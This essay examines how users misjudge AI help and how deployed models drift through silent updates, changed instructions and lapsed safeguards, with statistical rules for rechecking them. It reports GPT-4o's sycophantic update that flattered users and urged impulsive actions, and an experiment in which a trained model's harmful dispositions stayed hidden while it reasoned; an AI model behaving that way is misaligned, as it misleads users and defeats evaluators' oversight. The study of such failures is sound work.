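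Developers who say that AI speeds them up may therefore be right by now, but their reports are weak evidence, because developers said the same when AI was slowing them down. The reported gains have since become very large. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in spring 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected.

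People make the same mistake on much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small jobs such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a paragraph. People expected GPT-4o to save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds. They predicted fairly accurately how long they would take alone, but expected working with the AI to take half as long as it did. Using the AI made them slower on the easiest tasks.

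People also misjudge how well they answer questions with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT-4o on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but thought they had got about 17. A second experiment, which paid people for accurate estimates, had similar results. So people were right that the AI had helped, but they underestimated how often they were still wrong, which gives them less reason to check their answers.

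### What improves people's judgement

Using AI more doesn't seem to be enough to make people good at judging its reliability. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, while people who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had to use AI also became slightly more mistaken about how much time it saved. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

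Telling people about a system's limits has had a small effect at best. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanomas. Some had first learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction. What people learned beforehand explained about 3% of the variation in how closely their ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and made no significant difference to their trust in the system as a whole.

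The set of 15 predictions each person saw appeared to matter ten times as much, explaining over 30% of that variation. Much of this may be an artefact. Ratings averaged about 70 out of 100, and someone who answers 70 every time will look well calibrated if the AI is right on 70% of the cases they see, but badly calibrated if it is right on 50%. The set of cases explained only 6–7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

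People also got no better over the 15 cases, but they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. In an example from Lack and colleagues, the owner of a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take soon stops believing the display, because she is there when the cycle ends. Anthis and colleagues' participants also saw every result, and they adjusted their bids slightly.

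The nurse can give herself this kind of feedback. Before checking one of the system's answers, she writes down whether she believes it, and later she counts how often she believed the wrong ones. If the system is right 85% of the time, 40 questions will include only about six wrong answers, too few to show whether she can spot them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a different kind of feedback, on how learners had been using AI, and the learners handed less of their work over to it. But someone can rely on an AI less and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

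A more basic problem with displaying the AI's confidence is that it may not match the AI's accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. A user could correct for that by subtracting nine points, but the figure can only help her decide which answers to doubt if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one unusual task and found that, for five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when the model was wrong. Some models were simply more confident than others, so a high figure was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Even when confidence is informative, displaying it may not improve people's decisions. Palod and colleagues describe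 an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence.

Some methods mainly make people more sceptical. Bo and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, compared several ways to discourage over-reliance on language models. The methods reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at relying on the AI when it was right. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people had been relying on the AI too much or too little. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets already overrode the AI too often, so warning them to be careful would probably have made them less accurate.

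### What surveys of trust can add

Surveys usually ask people how much they trust an AI, which is a poor guide even to how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to the evidence for it. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less when they used this interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but they relied on its answers about as much as they did without the interface. They were short of time, which may be why they didn't act on their doubts.

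Trust is warranted when the system is reliable enough for the purpose, and a survey of users can't establish that. Asking users about accuracy instead of trust barely helps. In Ventura and colleagues' study, ratings of trust and estimates of accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87), so people may have been giving their general feeling about the AI in both answers.

Surveys are better evidence about what people value. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Germans what risks and benefits they saw in using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes, and how they weighed them. The answers can't show whether an AI settles disputes better than a judge. But Raz's independence condition depends partly on which decisions people have reason to keep for themselves or for other humans, and a court couldn't learn which those are by testing only the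 AI's accuracy. The people affected may also be unable to opt out, since someone whose opponent prepares a case with AI has to respond to it, whatever she thinks of the technology.

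## Observation of deployed systems: updates, drift and changed circumstances

Suppose the nurse works through her 250 questions and finds that the system does better than she does. That result holds for the system she tested, on those questions, compared with her. It can stop holding if the developer retrains or replaces the model, if the model's instructions, tools, memory or safeguards change, if the world or the questions change, or if she changes. Her screen may look the same in any of these cases.

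### A retrained model

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then users had complained widely, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

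The update had done well on OpenAI's scored tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials with users rely partly on such ratings too, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

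Three days is quick, but anyone could recognise this fault from a few replies, and a huge number of people were using ChatGPT. If the update had lowered the system's accuracy on questions about nurses' registration from 85% to 75%, each nurse would have got an occasional extra wrong answer, and few would have known it was wrong.

### One name, several models

OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Outsiders have since detected other changes by repeating their own tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in long conversations with ChatGPT. They tested ChatGPT-5 in August 2025 and again in October, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed although the model's name hadn't changed. The tests were small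 and the human graders agreed only moderately, so the size of the change is uncertain.

OpenAI points that name at whatever version ChatGPT currently uses. Names that refer to a fixed version should be more stable, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheap way to check this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model addresses run by ten companies and recorded the probability the model gave each possible next word. A lasting shift in those probabilities means the company has changed the model or the system that runs it.

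They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year per address. Two of the companies they contacted said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. None of OpenAI's 19 addresses changed in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.43 a year (3 ÷ 6.9). The method can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse.

Readers of published test results usually can't tell whether the results describe the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. Seven of them also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in 19 months. Verification is technically possible, since the hosting company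 Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets a tester confirm later that nothing has changed.

### The same model in different surroundings

Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the other. Grok's posts were public, and people noticed quickly. xAI said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

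A missing safeguard is much harder to notice, because a filter that isn't running looks just like one that has found nothing to block. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026 and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

Changing a setting can also expose a fault that earlier tests missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether they would comply with harmful requests or seek more resources than a task needed. One of the models reasons before it answers, and even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on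 correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so their users may encounter a fault that testers never saw. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause similar damage.

### Answers that expire

A correct answer can become wrong even while the system and its surroundings stay the same. For example, States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voter registration deadlines and postal voting procedures differ between American states and change with every election.

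The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, using questions that people often type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The results came out eight days before the election, when registration had already closed in many states.

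The 13.9% doesn't separate outdated answers from answers that were never right. In a similar test, the research organisation ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) did separate them, and found that 6% of answers were outdated, 6% were inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. On those figures, about half of the factual errors came from outdated facts, though the two tests used different questions.

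A chatbot can find this year's deadline if it searches the web. In Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. A tester who left search off would not be testing the system as deployed.

Anthropic made a related objection to the October test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had recently rewritten Claude's default instructions on its website for people who ask for voting advice, which is one way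 the website and the developer interface can differ.

The objection may not explain Claude's poor score, but it is fair in general. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same kinds of conversation through ChatGPT's website and through the developer interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Testers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that one interface is always worse.

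### New patients, and then a pandemic

The cases a system judges can change, as well as the facts. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, used data on patients from 2013 to 2015 to develop a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model ranked a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 76–83% in Epic's own figures. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were for patients without sepsis.

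Part of the gap depended on timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose from 63% to about 80%. But a warning is much less useful by then, because doctors may already suspect sepsis. No published test had established that the model could be trusted at Michigan, so strictly speaking that trust had not lapsed. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when the study appeared.

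*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Michigan hospital switched the model off in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because the mix of patients had changed and the model was producing spurious alerts. Staff noticed this more sudden change within weeks, whereas the missed cases took years to discover, probably because false alarms interrupt people.

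### Users who change

In explaining its failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and which the company hadn't made a priority. Its tests suited the questions people used to ask, and it learned this only after the update had gone wrong.

Raz's condition can also start or stop holding because the person's own judgement changes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after. The comparison wasn't randomised, so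 something else about the clinics or their patients may also have changed.

If the doctors did get worse, the AI would pass Raz's test more easily than before, even though it had not improved. Testing the AI alone could not reveal such a decline. The researchers found the apparent decline by comparing old records, and published the finding more than three years after the clinics had introduced the AI.

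### What a better version gets wrong

An update can raise a system's average accuracy and also introduce new mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version is right on 85% of the nurse's questions and the new one on 90%. The update may have corrected 5 answers in every 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 15 and made 10 wrong. In the second case, if she relies on the new version for a kind of question the old one got right, there is a 12% chance (10 ÷ 85) that it will now be wrong.

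To tell these cases apart, testers have to compare the versions' answers question by question. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, for example because one refuses and the other answers. It acknowledges that this measure misses changes in an answer's content, so testers also have to score whether each answer is correct.

The best-known comparison of versions is now old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, a result that made headlines, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports.

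The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test included only prime numbers, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and the update had only changed the guess.

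A later version of the study added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. If the March version recognised 97.6% of the primes in this test too, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by nearly always guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor's results for the March version were much worse, perhaps because the numbers or the wording differed. Their criticism explains the June score well but doesn't fully explain the fall.

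Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They saw evidence that users now needed slightly different wording to draw on GPT-4's abilities, but none that it had lost any. This distinction matters to a developer who can adjust the wording, but the nurse has no reason to suspect that her usual wording has stopped working, so for her the model is a worse adviser.

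Other results in the study were mixed. GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime number questions, and GPT-4 improved on questions that required combining several facts, but both made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code. *ChatLog* (2023) found that ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58% to 48% between March and April 2023, and suggests that adding some abilities in an update weakened others. The more recent comparison in *AutoLab* also included a model that did worse than its predecessor.

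Some differences between versions are random variation. As Kaplan notes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. If 5% of answers change after an update, the update may therefore not be the cause.

### How much of the old record still counts

There is a reasonable case for trusting a new version before anyone has tested it. The leading developers' models have improved on most tests for years, so someone who knows only that a version is newer should expect it to be at least as good. Updates are also so frequent that discarding the old record after each one would leave the nurse with no evidence much of the time.

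How much she should keep depends on how widely the effects of past updates have varied. Suppose they have typically fallen within s of their average, where s is the standard deviation. Even if she knew the old version's accuracy exactly, she would then be as unsure about the new one as if she had tested it on only

p(1 − p) ÷ s²

questions, where p is the accuracy. The table applies this to a system that is right 85% of the time. The middle column also allows for the uncertainty in her own 250 questions.

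| Spread of past updates' effects (s) | Her 250 old questions are worth | An endless old record is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 140 new questions | 319 |
| 5 points | 42 | 51 |
| 10 points | 12 | 13 |

If the spread is 5 points, thousands more results for the old version would hardly help her. Even if updates have added 3 points on average, the next one has about a 27% chance of making the system worse, assuming their effects follow a bell curve with the same spread.

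Her accuracy matters more than that 27%. She is right 75% of the time, so an update would have to lower the system's accuracy by more than 10 points before she became the better judge. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 0.5%, or about 10% if the spread is 10 points. A system with a large lead can therefore remain the better judge after an untested update, but one with a lead of two or three points may not.

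These chances are probably too optimistic for any narrow kind of question. Gains and losses on different subjects partly cancel out in a broad average, so accuracy on questions about registering British-trained nurses probably varies more between versions than the overall score does. The trend also covers only what somebody has measured. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and years of rising exam scores did not indicate that one of them would make the model flatter people.

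If the nurse has kept her 250 questions, she can test the new version on them in an afternoon. She should first check whether the regulator has changed any of the correct answers.

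## When to check again: statistical rules and institutional practice

Retesting a system on 250 questions takes the nurse an afternoon, so she can't do it every week. Raz's standard, that inquiry should suit the importance of the matter, applies to repeat checks as much as to the first one. She should check more often when the system is more likely to have changed, when mistakes would do more harm, and when she would be less likely to notice them without a check.

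A simple model turns this into a number. Suppose that the system gets worse r times a month on average, and that each fault costs h a month until a check reveals it. A check costs c. If people check every T months, a fault lasts about T/2 months, so the total monthly cost is

c ÷ T + r × h × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (r × h))

In an invented example, a clinic pays £100 per check, and its system develops a fault every two years. If the fault costs £300 a month, the clinic should check every four months, but if it costs £4,800 a month, the clinic should check monthly. The best checking frequency rises with the square root of the harm, so 16 times the harm justifies only four times as many checks.

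The formula overstates the value of looking for faults that people would notice anyway, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It also assumes that one check will reveal a fault, which is true only if the check covers enough cases.

### Checks by date and checks after an event

Some events are reasons to check at once. The developer may release a new version, or the nurse may start asking a new kind of question. The system may make a mistake she didn't expect, or contradict the regulator's website. Something has probably changed after such an event, but these checks rely on someone noticing it. Checks at fixed dates can catch changes that nobody noticed.

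A hospital can draw up a fuller list of events. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, in the tools, data and instructions around it, in its safeguards, or in the arrangements for human oversight. A hospital that watched only for new models would miss the other three kinds of change.

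Software can also raise an alarm when the system's cases start to look different, even if nobody knows the right answers. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) warns that the shifts such software detects may not affect performance. The software can also miss changes that do. If the regulator rewrote the rule for British-trained nurses, the nurses would keep asking the same questions, and software that looked only at the questions would find nothing unusual.

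*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses disagreement between predictive models to detect failures and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. It worked on standard tests and a large set of hospital data. But if all the models had learned the old registration rule, the method would raise no alarm when the rule changed.

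### Monitoring a sample of judged cases

Checking answers against the truth is more direct, but few developers of medical AI seem to have planned for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes current checks as often manual and sporadic, and proposes formal statistical tests instead. It leaves out language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler systems that predict a diagnosis or a risk.

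A hospital would begin by drawing a random sample of cases each month. It shouldn't rely on complaints, since it most needs to find the mistakes nobody noticed. Someone who hasn't seen the system's answers would then judge each case. The hospital also has to decide in advance how large a fall in accuracy would matter.

Whether to keep deferring to a system after its accuracy drops depends on how large its lead was over whoever would otherwise decide. If a hospital's doctors are right 85% of the time and the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the doctors become the better judges. Their accuracy can change too, so the hospital should have them answer some of the sampled cases unaided.

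Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs about 85 cases:

(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 85

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two choices. At 50 judged cases a month, the hospital has enough in under two months, but at five a month it needs 17 months. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so the results could come from several versions.

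The hospital won't want to wait for all 85 cases before looking at the results. But if it runs an ordinary test on the accumulated cases every month and raises the alarm at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% with one test to about 19% with ten.

A sequential test avoids this. The hospital keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 8/9 after each right answer, because right answers are 0.8/0.9 times as likely if accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. It doubles the score after each wrong answer, because wrong answers are then twice as likely (0.2 versus 0.1). Five mistakes in a row would take the score from 1 to 32.

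If accuracy is still 90%, the score doesn't grow on average, since 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. A score that starts at 1, can't become negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every case and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If accuracy is 80% from the start, the score takes about 73 cases on average to reach 20.

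This version is slow to detect a decline after the system has worked well for a long time. After 100 cases at 90% accuracy, the score is typically about 0.03, and a fall then takes about twice as long to detect. The usual remedy, called a CUSUM chart, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. Dolin and colleagues cite its use to track changes in the data that medical AI receives. With resets, false alarms will happen eventually, about once every 600 cases, but the chart detects a fall to 80% accuracy after about 53 cases on average.

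| Cases judged each month | Time to collect 85 cases | Average wait with the CUSUM chart | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 months | 1 month | 1 year |
| 5 | 17 months | 11 months | 10 years |

Even 50 cases a month can be too few. If a tenth of the patients are children, only about five of those cases will involve a child, so a decline in accuracy confined to children could last most of a year before a chart of their cases detected it. A chart of all patients would barely show the decline, because overall accuracy would fall by only one point.

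When a new version arrives, the hospital can immediately run it on the old judged cases, as the nurse can with her 250 questions. The hospital still needs fresh cases to find out whether its patients have changed.

### What regulators require when a system changes

In the United States, the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree some changes with the agency in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe the planned changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their effects. The agency reviews this plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the listed changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application. FDA guidance is not legally enforceable,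 as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

Such a plan suits a narrow device. The maker of a mole classifier can say it will retrain on more photographs of dark skin and specify the accuracy the new version must reach. The developer of a general chatbot would struggle to list the ways an update might change the chatbot's advice about careers.

Approving changes in advance also doesn't show how a device performs afterwards. On 30 September 2025, six weeks after issuing its guidance on planned changes, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure that performance and detect unplanned changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included what should trigger a reassessment.

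The European Union's AI Act specifies when a change to a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, such a change requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. Changes that the provider planned for in a system that keeps learning are exempt.

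The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems.

An amendment postponed much of this in July 2026. In the text published as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, the monitoring duty has already applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. Even if that is right, the duty is to monitor compliance with the high-risk requirements,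 so providers have little to monitor until those requirements apply.

For systems already on the market by those dates, the Act mostly applies only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This leaves a gap, because a system can become unreliable without a design change. For example, an old recruitment tool could keep ranking applicants by skills that employers no longer need.

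It is also unclear which changes count as substantial. CERRE imagines a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications or lower the cut-off for its shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Each change could affect who gets an interview, but CERRE doesn't think the law makes clear whether any of them requires a new assessment. Much depends on the scope of the original assessment, so a provider can avoid later ones by anticipating many changes at the start.

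In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. An update covered by the first system's change plan makes that system more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't changed. If the hospital checked only the first system, it would record an improvement.

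These rules don't fit general-purpose systems well. CERRE observes that such systems usually have no original conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a new version with. If the nurse's chatbot gets worse at career advice, the rules on substantial modification won't require anyone to test it again.

### How professions recheck their members

Professions mostly recheck their members at fixed intervals. In Britain, nurses renew their registration every three years and doctors every five, largely by showing that they have kept practising, learning and reflecting on feedback. American internists can keep their certification by answering up to 30 questions a quarter, which is closer to continuous monitoring than the alternative of a long exam every ten years.

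Airline pilots typically have a check in a simulator every six months, much more often than doctors renew their registration. This schedule fits the rule for AI quite closely. A pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people, and ordinary flights seldom show how a pilot would handle an engine fire, so nobody would notice if that skill faded. Pilots also need further training before they fly a different type of aircraft, even if their last check was recent.

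Checks several years apart work for people because their competence usually changes slowly. But a developer can replace a model overnight without changing its name, so a scheduled check can be out of date the next day. Testing a model is also much cheaper than testing a pilot, so there is little excuse for not testing each new version.

### What one person can do

Because the nurse uses the system only occasionally, she doesn't need to monitor it. It has to be reliable when she acts on its answer, so the best time to check it is just before she does something she can't easily undo, such as resigning from her job in Manchester.

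She can detect a large drop in accuracy with very few questions. If the system's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%, eight questions will usually be enough, counting three or more mistakes as a sign of a drop. A system that was still right 90% of the time would make that many mistakes only about 4% of the time. Detecting a fall to 80% takes the full 85 questions, which is too much work for most people on most subjects.

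One surprising mistake should make her check further but not give up on the system. In the running score, it counts as two-to-one evidence that accuracy has fallen to 80%, and six right answers in a row cancel it. The mistake is more worrying if the system used to answer the same question correctly and the rule hasn't changed.

### Relying on an auditor

An auditor could check thousands of cases and publish the results. The nurse would then have to judge the auditor instead of the system, which is the same novice–expert problem that Goldman's certifying examiners raised. But she may find this easier, because she can assess some evidence about an auditor without knowing anything about AI.

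An auditor's published results are the most useful evidence, especially if they include failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all systems are good enough, and that an auditor passes 95% of those and 30% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a system is good enough from 50% to 76%. If the auditor instead passes 90% of the rest, a pass raises that chance only to 51%. The nurse can't observe these rates directly, but she can see whether an auditor has ever failed anyone and whether the systems it passed later caused scandals.

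She can also find out whether there is an auditor and, if so, who pays them. For recruitment, education and most of the other high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. Article 43 allows the Commission to change this. Unless it does, a job applicant who learns that a screening tool passed its assessment knows only that the provider judged it compliant.

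Liability gives auditors a reason to be strict, because they must compensate people for carelessly passing a system. It works best where harm is easy to trace, as when a device gives the wrong dose. Someone who regretted moving to Melbourne would find it very hard to show that a careless audit was to blame.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, would base trust in AI as a source of knowledge on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and good epistemic behaviour. These demands are reasonable, although they come from people who work at Google, which sells such systems. Auditors can check competence and falsifiability when an AI makes a claim about visas, but hardly when it advises someone to leave a job.

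Passing or failing a safety audit isn't evidence of how good a system's judgement is, either. The AI Act's requirements include risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A provider can meet them without showing that its system judges better than the people who would otherwise decide, which is what Raz's condition requires. A chatbot could refuse every dangerous request and still give mediocre career advice.

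To audit an AI system's judgement, an auditor would have to compare its answers with those its users reach alone, for each kind of question and each new version of the system. The auditor could do this within a few weeks for questions about nurses' registration. For the decision to move abroad, the auditor would need a randomised trial that followed people for years.
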